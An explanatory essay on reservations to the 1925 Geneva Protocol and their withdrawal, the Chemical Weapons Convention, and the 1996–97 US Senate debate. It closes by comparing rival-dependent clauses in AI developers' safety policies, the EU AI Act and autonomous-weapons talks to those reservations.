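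The first difference is that a release clause took effect at once, whereas a state that gives notice of withdrawal on the day of the attack remains bound for another 90 days. During that time it may not make gas, acquire it or prepare its forces to use it. According to the U.S. government's *Article-by-Article Analysis*, the negotiators added the ban on military preparations partly to make a quick "breakout" harder. A state that had obeyed the Convention would have no chemical weapons on the ninety-first day and would have to start from almost nothing. Even Iran, which was not bound by such a treaty in the 1980s, had only a limited chemical capability by the end of an eight-year war.

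A state that leaves the Convention also ends its treaty duties towards all 192 other members, including neighbours that had nothing to do with the attack and may respond by arming themselves. It loses its right to receive help under Article X and to demand inspections, and it becomes subject to the trade limits on non-parties just when it is trying to build chemical weapons.

Finally, Article XVI provides that leaving the Convention does not affect a state's obligations under other rules of international law, "particularly the Geneva Protocol of 1925". A state that leaves still may not use gas first against another party to the Protocol. Whether it may retaliate with gas depends on whether it made a reservation allowing this and whether that reservation is still in force.

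These obstacles would not stop every government. A state that had secretly kept its gas could use it as soon as the 90-day notice period ended, and one with a large chemical industry could produce gas more quickly. No state had left the Convention by November 2026, but North Korea cited a very similar clause when it announced its departure from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003.

### The American debate of 1996–97

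President Bill Clinton sent the Convention to the Senate in November 1993. Treaties need a two-thirds majority there, so opponents had a real chance of stopping it. The debate that followed was the fullest public argument over whether a major power should give up its chemical deterrent in return for the protections described above.

Spring, who testified against the treaty in March 1996, argued that an enemy with gas would have little reason not to use it against American troops who could not retaliate in kind. He added that without chemical weapons, the United States would have to rely on nuclear weapons to deter such attacks, which would make nuclear war more likely. He also objected that the treaty gave the United States the same rights and duties as Costa Rica, although American forces were much more likely to face a chemical attack.

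Theodor Rebarber (1994), in an earlier Heritage Foundation paper also called *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, had proposed an alternative treaty modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which allows five states to have nuclear weapons. The United States would keep a chemical stockpile to deter Russia, Iraq and North Korea. Rebarber suggested that the other four permanent members of the Security Council should have the same right, since otherwise they might have to enforce a treaty they were violating themselves.

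Rebarber's plan would have legalised Russia's stockpile, the largest in the world and one of the stockpiles that American chemical weapons were supposed to deter. It also relied on an idea most governments had already rejected, that some parties should keep a right to retaliate that others lacked. Rebarber wanted the United States to keep the option of a nuclear reply in extraordinary circumstances even if it kept its chemical weapons, so his plan would not have ended the use of nuclear threats to deter chemical attacks.

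The military leadership supported the Convention. General John Shalikashvili, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told senators that the United States could deter chemical attacks with protective equipment and overwhelming conventional force. He cited the 1991 Gulf War as proof that the country did not need to threaten retaliation in kind.

The Gulf War is weaker evidence than Shalikashvili suggested. The United States still had a large chemical stockpile during the war, and President Bush did not renounce retaliation with gas until May 1991, after the war had ended. Iraq also had reason to fear a nuclear response. Its restraint is consistent with Shalikashvili's view, but it does not show that conventional threats alone would have been enough.

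Secretary of Defense William Perry said that the United States could respond devastatingly to a chemical attack without nuclear weapons, but he did not rule out using them. The critics were therefore right that giving up chemical weapons left a possible role for nuclear weapons in deterring chemical attacks.

The administration's stronger argument was that American law already required the country to destroy most of its chemical weapons. Rejecting the Convention would not have preserved the deterrent unless Congress also reversed that policy. The United States would still have destroyed most of its stockpile, but other countries would have had no new duty towards it to destroy theirs. As a non-party, it would also have faced the Convention's limits on chemical trade, and no American could have served as an inspector, because the Convention reserves those posts for citizens of its parties.

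The Senate Foreign Relations Committee recommended approval, with seven conditions and eleven declarations, in *Senate Executive Report 104-33* (1996). The committee's chairman, Jesse Helms, opposed the treaty. The administration feared losing the vote planned for September 1996 and had it postponed.

The argument resumed the following spring under a deadline, because enough other states had ratified the Convention for it to enter into force on 29 April 1997 with or without the United States. Three former secretaries of defense, James Schlesinger, Caspar Weinberger and Donald Rumsfeld, testified against the Convention.

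The Senate approved the Convention on 24 April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, seven more than it needed, and attached 28 conditions. In one of them, the Senate accepted part of the critics' case, stating that without the option of chemical retaliation, the United States had to re-examine its promises not to use nuclear weapons against states that had none.

Before the final vote, senators removed five other conditions. One would have delayed American ratification until Russia had ratified, and another until several states with suspected chemical weapons programmes, including China, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea and Syria, had joined. Both would have made American membership depend on rivals' actions, much as the plan to keep 2 per cent of the stockpile had. North Korea has never joined, so the second condition would have kept the United States outside the Convention to this day.

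## When were the reservations withdrawn, and do the remaining ones matter?

The Chemical Weapons Convention did not cancel any reservation to the Geneva Protocol, so each government had to withdraw its own by written notice to the French government. Eighteen states have withdrawn theirs completely. Ireland was the first, in 1972, and Portugal the most recent, in 2014. A government may announce a withdrawal long before France receives the notice, so the years below can differ from those in other lists.

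| Year | State | What it gave up | Before the Convention opened for signature (January 1993)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | Ireland | Whole reservation | Yes |
| 1986 | Australia | Whole reservation | Yes |
| 1989 | New Zealand | Whole reservation | Yes |
| 1990 | Czechoslovakia, Mongolia | Whole reservation | Yes |
| 1991 | Bulgaria, Chile, Romania | Whole reservation | Yes |
| 1991 | Britain, Canada | Retaliation with germ weapons only | Yes |
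| 1992 | Spain | Whole reservation | Yes |
| 1995 | Netherlands | Whole reservation | No |
| 1996 | France, South Africa | Whole reservation | No |
| 1997 | Belgium | Whole reservation | No |
| 1999 | Estonia | Whole reservation | No |
| 1999 | Canada | The rest | No |
| 2001 | Russia | Whole reservation | No |
| 2002 | Britain | The rest | No |
| 2002 | South Korea | Retaliation with germ weapons only | No |
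| 2003 | Portugal | Release clause | No |
| 2014 | Portugal | Parties-only clause | No |

### Before and after the Convention

Nine of the eighteen complete withdrawals came before January 1993, so the finished Convention cannot have caused them, but the negotiations may have. In 1983 the delegations agreed in principle that the treaty would ban use as well as possession, and from then on governments could see that they might lose their right to retaliate. Australia, which withdrew in 1986, had already proposed coordinated export controls as part of its work against chemical weapons. New Zealand withdrew in 1989, the year of the Paris Conference.

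Ireland withdrew its reservations in February 1972, well before the chemical talks had a shared draft. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature two months later, so the government probably had that treaty in mind. By withdrawing, Ireland also gave up the right to retaliate with gas, although no treaty yet banned possessing it.

Domestic politics may explain four more withdrawals, those of Czechoslovakia, Mongolia, Bulgaria and Romania. All four had been Soviet allies, and they withdrew their reservations in 1990 or 1991, when communist governments were losing power. Their new leaders had wider reasons to drop old military policies.

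The larger military powers withdrew their reservations late or not at all. France withdrew in 1996, Russia in 2001 and Britain in 2002, while the United States and China have kept theirs. The Convention had already made it unlawful for Russia and Britain to retaliate with gas by the time they withdrew. France withdrew a year before the Convention took effect, but more than three years after it opened for signature, so none of the three was giving up a right that it could expect to use for much longer.

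NTI's page *Geneva Protocol* links the withdrawals especially to the entry into force of the Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention. The link is much weaker for the Biological Weapons Convention. It took effect in 1975, and no state withdrew its own reservation over the next eleven years, although Barbados declined to inherit Britain's in 1976.

Eighteen states have completely withdrawn their reservations, and slightly more, about 21, still have reservations on record. Of the 19 states known to have had reservations when the Second World War began, all but India and Iraq have withdrawn them. Among states that made reservations after the war, only Mongolia has withdrawn completely. Zanders writes that most parties have withdrawn their reservations, but this is true only of the older group. The motive Zanders gives, avoiding a contradiction with the two conventions,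 is plausible.

### Giving up germ retaliation first

On 27 September 1991, Britain's disarmament ambassador in Geneva told a conference on the Biological Weapons Convention that Britain would withdraw part of its reservation. Douglas Hogg, a Foreign Office minister, told Parliament that this part had preserved "our right to retaliate in kind if biological weapons were used against us" (Hansard, *HC Deb 16 October 1991 vol 196 c156W*). Britain kept its right to retaliate with gas if gas was used against it.

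In 1991, the biological half of the reservation was much less useful to Britain than the chemical half. The Biological Weapons Convention had barred its members from possessing biological weapons since 1975, so Britain had none it could lawfully use to retaliate in kind. No treaty yet barred it from possessing chemical weapons, and negotiators in Geneva were still eleven months from a final text of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Britain had proposed the same distinction between biological and chemical retaliation to the League of Nations in 1933.

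Britain listed the reservations among the Protocol's weaknesses in 1968 but kept its own in full until 1991. Even then, it withdrew only the part covering biological weapons, which the Biological Weapons Convention had already made useless.

Canada made the same partial withdrawal in 1991 and withdrew the rest of its reservation in 1999. South Korea also withdrew its reservation for germ weapons only, in 2002. Its choice is harder to explain because it already belonged to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which was in force and made the gas half of its reservation as unusable as the germ half. South Korea may have wanted a fallback in case the Convention failed, since its most likely enemy, North Korea, had not joined, or it may have seen no urgency.

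Members of the Biological Weapons Convention hold a conference roughly every five years to review it, and they have used these conferences to press for the withdrawal of the reservations. It was awkward for a government that had promised never to possess biological weapons to keep claiming a right to use them. The British announcement came at the third conference. Five states withdrew all or part of a reservation in 1991, more than in any other year.

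The conference cannot explain all five withdrawals, because Bulgaria, Chile and Romania gave up the right to retaliate with gas as well as with biological weapons, which the Biological Weapons Convention did not require. President Bush had renounced retaliation with gas for the United States in May of that year, on condition that the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect.

Portugal withdrew its reservation by clause rather than by weapon. In 2003 it withdrew the release clause, which had allowed it to answer gas with gas. Until 2014 it kept the parties-only clause, which limited its duty to other parties. That limit added almost nothing to the Protocol's own text, which may be why Portugal did not hurry to remove it.

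### Serbia and the missing notice

A domestic decision to withdraw a reservation has no effect on the other parties until they receive notice through the French government. Accession similarly takes effect on the date when that government notifies the other parties, according to NTI's *1925 Geneva Protocol Text* (1925).

Serbia took over Yugoslavia's place in the Protocol in 2003. Its parliament voted in May 2009 to withdraw the reservation it believed it had inherited, and the withdrawal was public by 2010. But Serbia apparently never notified the French government, so other parties may still treat the reservation as valid.

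Serbia may not have had a reservation to withdraw, since the Dutch treaty series lists none for Yugoslavia. Croatia, Slovenia and North Macedonia, which also emerged from Yugoslavia, joined the Protocol without one.

In larger countries too, political announcements can come before formal withdrawal. Some accounts credit President Boris Yeltsin with ending Russia's claimed right to retaliate in kind against germ weapons, but Russia did not formally withdraw its reservation until 2001, after he had left office at the end of 1999. Bush's 1991 promise never led to a formal withdrawal, and the American reservation is still on record.

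### The General Assembly's repeated request

The UN General Assembly has asked for years that the remaining states withdraw their reservations. *Measures to uphold the authority of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* (resolution 79/48, 2024) is the latest request, and calls on states that "continue to maintain reservations" to withdraw them. The Assembly passed resolutions under the same title in 2016, 2018, 2020 and 2022.

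On 2 December 2024, the UN General Assembly passed resolution 79/48 by 181 votes to none, with 2 abstentions. Malaysia was the lead sponsor of an earlier one in 2004, which passed by 179 votes to none, with 5 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will, a group that follows UN disarmament talks.

At least nine of the 21 states that still have a retaliation reservation must have voted in 2024 for the resolution urging them to withdraw it. Ten of the UN's 193 members did not vote and two abstained, and the minimum of nine assumes that all twelve were among the 21.

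They could do so without consequence, because the resolution is not legally binding, sets no deadline and names no state. It has also had no visible effect. The last recorded withdrawal was Portugal's in 2014, two years before the first of the five most recent resolutions.

The Assembly also asked the UN Secretary-General to report on the subject to its 81st session, which opened in September 2026. For the 2024 session he supplied a note, while most of the other documents in the UN General Assembly's *General and complete disarmament* (2024) were full reports. The Assembly's disarmament committee was voting on drafts for the 81st session in early November 2026, according to The New Indian Express' *India, Israel vote against UN draft on regional arms control*. UA.News' *UN Committee Backs Japan’s Nuclear Disarmament Resolution* reports that the full Assembly was due to vote in early December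 on another of the committee's drafts, a Japanese text on nuclear disarmament. A new resolution on the Protocol would normally reach its final vote around then.

### Who still has a reservation?

A page that NTI stopped updating in April 2026 lists 23 states with reservations. Two of them should not be counted as claiming a right to retaliate. Syria's statement concerned only its relations with Israel. Thailand is probably listed by mistake, since there is no reservation in its 1931 ratification or in the UN's record of it.

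Only four UN members are not parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention: Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan. Egypt joined the Geneva Protocol without a reservation, and South Sudan has not joined it. Israel and North Korea are therefore the only states with a reservation that are not also bound by the Convention's unconditional ban.

| Chemical Weapons Convention | States with a retaliation reservation still on record |
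|---|---|
| Members (19) | Algeria, Angola, Bahrain, Bangladesh, Cambodia, China, Fiji, India, Iraq, Jordan, Kuwait, Libya, Nigeria, Papua New Guinea, Serbia, Solomon Islands, South Korea, United States, Vietnam |
| Non-members (2) | Israel, North Korea |

Nine of these 21 were missing from the early-1990s list used for the earlier count of 39 reserving states: Algeria, Angola, Bahrain, Bangladesh, Cambodia, North Korea, Serbia, the Solomon Islands and Vietnam. The true total was therefore probably closer to 48.

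Some entries are doubtful. A government in exile joined the Protocol on Cambodia's behalf in 1983, and 13 states, including France, objected that it had no power to do so. The restored kingdom said in 1993 that it considered itself bound by the Protocol, but that statement leaves open whether it also adopted the reservation made by the government in exile. Eswatini and Yemen may also belong on the list, but both are members of the Convention, so adding them would not change the second row.

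Some former colonies kept reservations that the states that wrote them later withdrew. Fiji and the Solomon Islands retained Britain's when they became independent, and Papua New Guinea retained Australia's. When Britain and Australia later withdrew their own reservations, those of the three new states were unaffected because each was by then a party in its own right. About 18 more successor states, among them Jamaica, Pakistan and Ukraine, said nothing about their predecessors' reservations and may have inherited them by default.

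The Protocol had 146 parties in April 2025. Because a reservation applies to both states in a pair, the 21 that remain still affect roughly a quarter of the possible pairs. The share is nearly half if successor states that have said nothing about reservations are included. In 1939 it was about 70 per cent. The withdrawals have therefore changed the Protocol as a whole less than the list of well-known states that made them suggests, and the Chemical Weapons Convention is mainly responsible for ending the right to retaliate.

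### What a remaining reservation can still do

The 19 Convention members that still have reservations may not retaliate with gas, even if their reservations allow it. But a non-member at war with one of them can still rely on that member's reservation.

The table applies the two treaties to some imaginary wars. It leaves out customary law and reprisals for the moment.

| First gas attack | May the victim reply with gas? | Reason |
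|---|---|---|
| China attacks the United States | No | The United States is in the Convention |
| North Korea attacks South Korea | No | South Korea is in the Convention |
| South Korea attacks North Korea | Yes | North Korea is outside the Convention, and both states have reservations |
| The United States attacks Egypt | Yes | Egypt is outside the Convention and can rely on the American reservation |
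| Britain attacks Egypt | Disputed | Neither has a reservation, so Egypt would have to argue that the breach ended the Protocol between them |
| Egypt attacks Israel | Yes | Israel is outside the Convention and has a reservation |
| Israel attacks Egypt | Yes | Egypt can rely on Israel's reservation |

Keeping a reservation puts a member of the Convention at a disadvantage. The American reservation no longer lets the United States retaliate with gas against anyone, but it would still help Egypt or North Korea retaliate against the United States.

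The clause on allies in the American reservation makes this worse, because it releases either side from the ban on gas when an enemy's ally breaks the Protocol. Suppose the United States and an ally were at war with Egypt, and the ally used gas. Egypt could claim a right under the Protocol to use gas on American troops, even if those troops had used none. If the United States withdrew its reservation, Egypt would lose that claim.

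This danger is remote and unlikely to persuade a government that has left its reservation alone for decades. But a member of the Convention gives up no lawful military option by withdrawing its reservation. It loses only a possible argument it could use if it ever leaves the Convention.

The old rules survive almost intact among states outside the Chemical Weapons Convention. Israel, Egypt and North Korea are all parties to the Protocol. In any pair of them, at least one state has a reservation, so both could claim a right under the Protocol to retaliate with gas if the other used it first. No other two parties both still have that freedom towards each other.

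### Does customary law forbid retaliation anyway?

A reservation changes only a state's obligations under the treaty. If customary international law separately forbids retaliation with gas, it prohibits Israel and North Korea from using gas in retaliation, despite the reservations they made when they joined the Protocol.

The customary ban on using chemical weapons may have begun with the same exception for retaliation that the reservations contained. In the 1940s the United States treated only *first* use as contrary to customary law. A lawyer arguing that customary law now bans retaliation in kind has to show that states have since abandoned the exception.

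There is a good deal of evidence that the remaining reservations have lost their force. The 193 parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention have promised never to use the weapons, even in retaliation. International bodies have also widened the ban without mentioning an exception for retaliation. In 1995 the appeals chamber of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia found a general consensus that the ban covers civil wars, and in 2005 the International Committee of the Red Cross concluded that the ban in customary law does too. According to Zanders, the Protocol's language also helped to define the use of these weapons as a war crime in the 1998 statute of the International Criminal Court. That definition has no exception for a soldier whose enemy used gas first.

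In 1988 Iraq claimed that Iran had used gas first, and so relied on the old exception for retaliation. Syria and Russia later denied other governments' accusations that they had used chemical weapons. A government that believed retaliation was lawful would have had less reason to deny using them. However, neither had a retaliation reservation to cite by then, and both belonged to the Convention when they faced the most recent accusations.

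Votes in the General Assembly support the same conclusion, though less strongly. In 1969, when the Assembly declared the use of all chemical and biological agents in war contrary to international law, 39 states voted against or abstained. In 2024, only two abstained on the call to withdraw reservations. The two texts dealt with different questions, and the earlier dispute was largely about tear gas and herbicides, but no state still openly defends a right of retaliation in the Assembly.

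States in the Convention refrain from retaliation because a treaty requires it, so their conduct does not prove that they think non-members have the same duty. This weakness in the evidence is hard to remove because the best evidence would come from non-members, and there are only four. Legal critics have raised a similar problem with the ban in civil wars, pointing out that governments have repeatedly used gas in such wars and that few military manuals forbid it there.

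Israel and North Korea could also argue that they never accepted the new rule. International lawyers generally accept that a state can stay outside a customary rule if it objected openly and consistently while the rule was forming. Both states' reservations are public and still in place. But a reservation filed decades ago and not repeated since is weak proof of consistent objection, so either government would need to show that it had defended its right to retaliate more recently.

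Even if customary law generally bans chemical retaliation, the law of reprisals might still permit it in an extreme case. Members of the Convention cannot use this argument, because the words "never under any circumstances" rule out chemical reprisals. Israel or North Korea, which are not members, could try it, but they would have to meet the strict conditions on reprisals. Customary law may therefore have narrowed these two states' right to retaliate without ending it.

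Customary international law probably no longer includes an exception for retaliation. The written reservations still matter, however, because the change is not clear enough to prevent a government that wanted to retaliate from using its reservation to dispute the rule.

### Would a reservation revive if a state left the Convention?

The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention never settled whether a state that left the Convention could again use its old reservation to the Geneva Protocol. Governments' actions since then suggest that the reservations still exist and could become usable again.

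The reservations do not seem to have lapsed when the Convention took effect in April 1997, as a majority of delegations in 1989 had expected. Canada, Estonia, Russia, Britain and Portugal withdrew reservations in the years that followed. The General Assembly still asks states to withdraw reservations that they "continue to maintain", and nearly every member of the Convention votes for that wording.

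The Convention probably stops its members from acting on their reservations for as long as they belong to it, rather than ending the reservations outright. Zanders explains that governments later withdrew theirs to avoid a contradiction. This is compatible with the view that the Convention had already ended the reservations and the withdrawals were only housekeeping, but there would have been no contradiction to avoid if the reservations had lost all legal force.

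If so, what a state may do after leaving the Convention depends on whether it has already withdrawn its reservation. Britain has withdrawn its reservation and could not ordinarily restore it. After leaving, it could retaliate with gas only if its enemy had a reservation of its own, if the enemy's breach had ended the Protocol between them, or if the retaliation qualified as a reprisal. The United States could rely on its existing reservation to retaliate once its 90 days' notice of withdrawal had expired.

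Customary law might still prohibit retaliation with gas, but the case would not be conclusive either way. The United States could argue that it has long treated customary law as banning only first use. Its opponents would quote Bush, who renounced retaliation with gas "against any state" in 1991. American lawyers could answer that he tied this promise to the Convention's entry into force and that it should not outlast American membership.

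Because a revived reservation would not supply a departing state with chemical weapons, it would matter most to a government that had secretly kept a stockpile, or to members preparing for the Convention to collapse. In a collapse, the 17 pre-war reserving states that have withdrawn reservations would fall back on the Protocol with fewer exceptions than they originally had, while the United States, China and India would keep their current ones.

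## Which limits on AI depend on what others do?

Under the old reservations, a state's duty depended on what other states had promised (the parties-only clause) or on whether they kept to the ban (the release clause). Some limits on artificial intelligence (AI) now contain similar conditions, most clearly those set by Anthropic and OpenAI, two American companies that develop some of the most capable AI models. Each has published a policy for models that could cause a catastrophe, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, and each policy takes account of what rival developers do.

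| Existing limit | How rivals' conduct can change it | Nearest clause in the old reservations |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's required safeguards, until February 2026 | Anthropic could lower them if a rival reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent ones | Release clause |
| Anthropic's promise to delay its most capable models, since February 2026 | It applies only if Anthropic is clearly ahead or all its close rivals are careful | Parties-only clause, in part |
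| OpenAI's required safeguards | OpenAI may lower them if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones | Release clause |
| The European Union's AI Act | No effect | None |
| American and Chinese statement on nuclear weapons | No effect stated | None |

A company can change its policy much more easily than a state can leave a treaty. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the board can approve a new text after consulting a separate oversight trust, and the company may publish it as late as the day it takes effect. Anthropic issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Because it can revise the policy this way, Anthropic doesn't need a release clause to abandon a promise lawfully. The clause is mainly a way to let the public and rival companies know when Anthropic expects to do so.

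### OpenAI's release clause

OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, sets out the safeguards a model needs once it reaches certain dangerous capabilities. The company revised it in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company may adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It set four limits on this option. OpenAI must:

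- confirm rigorously that the risks have actually changed;
- acknowledge the adjustment publicly;
- judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

This is a release clause, but a narrower one than France's. The French reservation took effect automatically and set no limit on the response. OpenAI has to decide to make a change and announce it, and its *Preparedness Framework* limits the change to the capability area in which the rival acted. If a rival released a model that helped people make germ weapons, OpenAI could relax its safeguards on biology but not those on hacking. The Dutch reservation was similarly limited, covering gas but not germ weapons.

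Like the law of reprisals, OpenAI's conditions require restraint even after someone else has behaved badly. But unlike that law, they do not require the company to aim at changing the rival's behaviour or to restore its own safeguards once the rival improves. OpenAI also decides for itself whether it has met the conditions, much as each government would have decided for itself whether an enemy had broken the Geneva Protocol.

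The limit on overall risk may be weakest when it matters most, after a dangerous model without safeguards is on the market. People who want to misuse AI can then already do so, and a second poorly protected model may add little to the danger. Each developer could reach that conclusion about its own model, and if several then relaxed their safeguards, the total increase in risk could be large even though each had judged its own share small. Keeping its safeguards stronger than the rival's would prevent OpenAI from having the weakest safeguards in the industry, but they could still be nearly as weak as the rival's.

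Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI planned to rewrite its safety rules, so the clause may not survive in this form.

### Anthropic's policy before February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, describes the old policy as including a commitment to pause.

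A footnote qualified this commitment. If another developer passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own requirements. It reasoned that its model would then add little to the risk. It promised in that case to acknowledge the overall danger and to press the American government for regulation. The first version of the policy, from 2023, had a narrower exception for extreme emergencies, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

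Anthropic now describes its previous policy as one that applied "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". That fairly describes the main text but not the footnote. The old policy worked like the Geneva Protocol with a release clause, in that the duty applied from the start but a rival's conduct could end it.

### Anthropic's promise to delay

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) reversed that order. It took effect on 24 February and introduced an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". In the July version, Anthropic promises to delay a model in only two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. A model reaches that level if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research has roughly doubled the pace of progress.

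In the first situation, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It must then delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The promise ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

In the second situation, other companies have such models or soon will, and there is strong evidence that all of them can make a strong argument that they have contained the risk. Anthropic must then match or exceed their protection, and delay until it can.

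| Close competitors | Their safeguards | Must Anthropic delay a model whose risks it has not contained? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not relevant | Yes, while its lead remains significant |
| One or more | All strong | Yes, until its protection is at least as good as theirs |
| One or more | At least one weak | No |
| Unclear | Unclear | No, unless Anthropic judges that one of the first two cases applies |

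In April 2026, Anthropic made explicit that it may also pause in other cases and "would strongly consider" doing so, which is much weaker than promising to pause.

The second situation resembles Spain's reservation of 1929, under which Spain owed the duty only to states that accepted and observed it. The first has no real counterpart in the reservations, because no state promised to give up gas only for as long as it was ahead of its enemies in chemical weapons. A lead condition depends on what rivals can do, even if they have broken no promise and behaved responsibly.

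The burden of proof has also changed. Under the French reservation, the duty stayed in force until an enemy broke it. Anthropic's duty to delay begins only when it has good evidence about its rivals, and the company admits that it will often not know enough to tell which situation applies. Because AI companies keep much of their work secret, it may usually be unable to tell.

If Anthropic and two competitors all have highly capable models, one competitor's weak safeguards are enough to release Anthropic from its duty to delay, even if the other competitor's safeguards are strong. If the competitor with strong safeguards had the same policy, it would have no duty to delay either. The nearest precedent is Czechoslovakia's 1938 reservation, which a breach by any state could trigger.

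The French reservation freed France from the ban only against the side that had broken it. Anthropic could hardly have copied this condition, because an army can use gas on one enemy and spare everyone else, while a developer that ends a delay and releases a model competes with careful and careless rivals alike. Conditions that worked between pairs of states therefore have to cover the whole industry when applied to AI developers.

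Anthropic also explains its new policy this way. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the careless developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It says this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic (2026) presented the new policy as a way to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

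In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the online forum LessWrong, one critic called the change from an unconditional to a conditional policy "massive" and argued that the earlier text was worded as unconditional. The footnote makes the old policy less absolute than that, but the critic is right about the size of the change. Anthropic once had to justify an exception to its promise, and now it has to establish that the promise applies.

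Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry contain something closer to a parties-only clause. Anthropic recommends that developers of highly capable models protect them from theft by the strongest attackers who are not subject to a credible industry-wide safety regime. Companies inside such a regime would not have to guard against theft by one another. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations on its own.

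Under another clause in the appendix, if a competitor introduces a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar or lower cost, Anthropic promises to make a serious effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay a model in the meantime. None of the reservations to the Geneva Protocol increased a state's obligations in response to another state's good behaviour.

### Promises that companies keep whatever their rivals do

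Anthropic separates these conditional promises from plans it expects to carry out whatever other companies do. It will maintain or improve its protections against people using its models to make chemical or biological weapons, including automatic filters and controls on who may bypass them. It will also publish regular reports on the risks of its models, show the full versions to at least 200 employees, and let staff report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously.

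The September 2026 pledges on outside evaluators also appear to be unconditional. According to the news agency ANI, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed three steps on 12 September: placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first without waiting for anyone else, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, then promised that his company would match it. As ANI reported them, neither pledge includes a right to stop if the other company does. OpenAI's promise followed Anthropic's, but that alone does not make it conditional. The other two steps cannot work without other companies and governments.

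On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. A company can do all of these things even if its competitors do none of them. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a signatory could stop complying without a release clause.

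The promises that do not depend on rivals mostly concern disclosure, supervision and protections already in place. Anthropic's conditions apply to delaying a model, which hurts a developer far more if others carry on. OpenAI's clause only partly fits this pattern, because it covers safeguards as well as release decisions. But strong safeguards can also be expensive or make a product less useful, so a company has similar reasons to worry about competitors that have none.

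### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act imposes binding duties that do not depend on what other countries or companies do. It applies to developers that offer their models in the EU, wherever they are based. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, explain that the Act presumes a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations to train it. Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

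Under the EU AI Act, a company selling in Europe has the same duties even if a competitor releases a dangerous model in Asia. The competitor must meet those duties too if it wants to sell in Europe, which removes part of the reason for a reciprocity condition. The Act does not help against a developer that never sells there, and it does not cover AI systems made only for military use.

The Act also limits how far companies can use their own release clauses. OpenAI's separate Frontier Governance Framework explains how the company's practices fit the EU's code of practice and California's law on frontier AI transparency. It describes some internal practices under the Preparedness Framework as going beyond current legal requirements. OpenAI's policy could allow it to relax those additional practices if a rival were careless, but the company would still have to obey the law.

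The Act does not ban training very large models, so it is much less restrictive than a pause would be. It has no reciprocity condition, but that is weak evidence about whether governments would accept a stricter limit without one.

### What governments have promised

At a meeting in Peru in November 2024, President Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France made a similar commitment in 2022. The American and Chinese statement contains no exception allowing either country to hand the decision to a machine if the other or Russia does. It is not a treaty and provides for no inspections.

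Neither government gave up much by making this statement if it did not want to let a computer start a nuclear war. That is why they did not need a reciprocity condition, just as the United States did not need one when it gave up little by making its promise on germ weapons.

The newer contacts between the United States and China do not yet limit AI. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for dealing with AI incidents and a series of talks it called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Axios reported that the next exchange was due by November. Neither government has promised to hold back any kind of AI development if the other does the same.

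### Autonomous weapons

Talks on autonomous weapons have gone on much longer. These weapons, which do not have to use AI, select and attack targets without a human approving each strike. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted states to conclude a binding agreement on them by the end of 2026, but states missed that deadline. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding agreement on autonomous weapons.

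The conference instead gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) reports that before the conference, the experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument but not on its legal status.

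In October, 163 states in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee had backed a resolution calling for negotiations. About 100 states supported binding rules within a fairly short time, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. The Convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single party can block a new measure.

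Under the consensus rule, a limit can be adopted only if every party consents. A reciprocity condition in the limit itself is different because it would release a state that had already joined if others broke the limit. A binding protocol could still forbid certain weapons regardless of what an enemy did with its own.

A new protocol on autonomous weapons would inherit a parties-only rule from its parent treaty, the 1980 Convention. Under Article 7, states that have accepted a protocol remain bound towards one another even if an outsider joins the war, but they owe the outsider the same duties only if it accepts and applies the protocol and notifies the depositary. Unless the drafters chose different wording, a state could therefore be free under the protocol to use a banned autonomous weapon against a country that had not accepted the ban.

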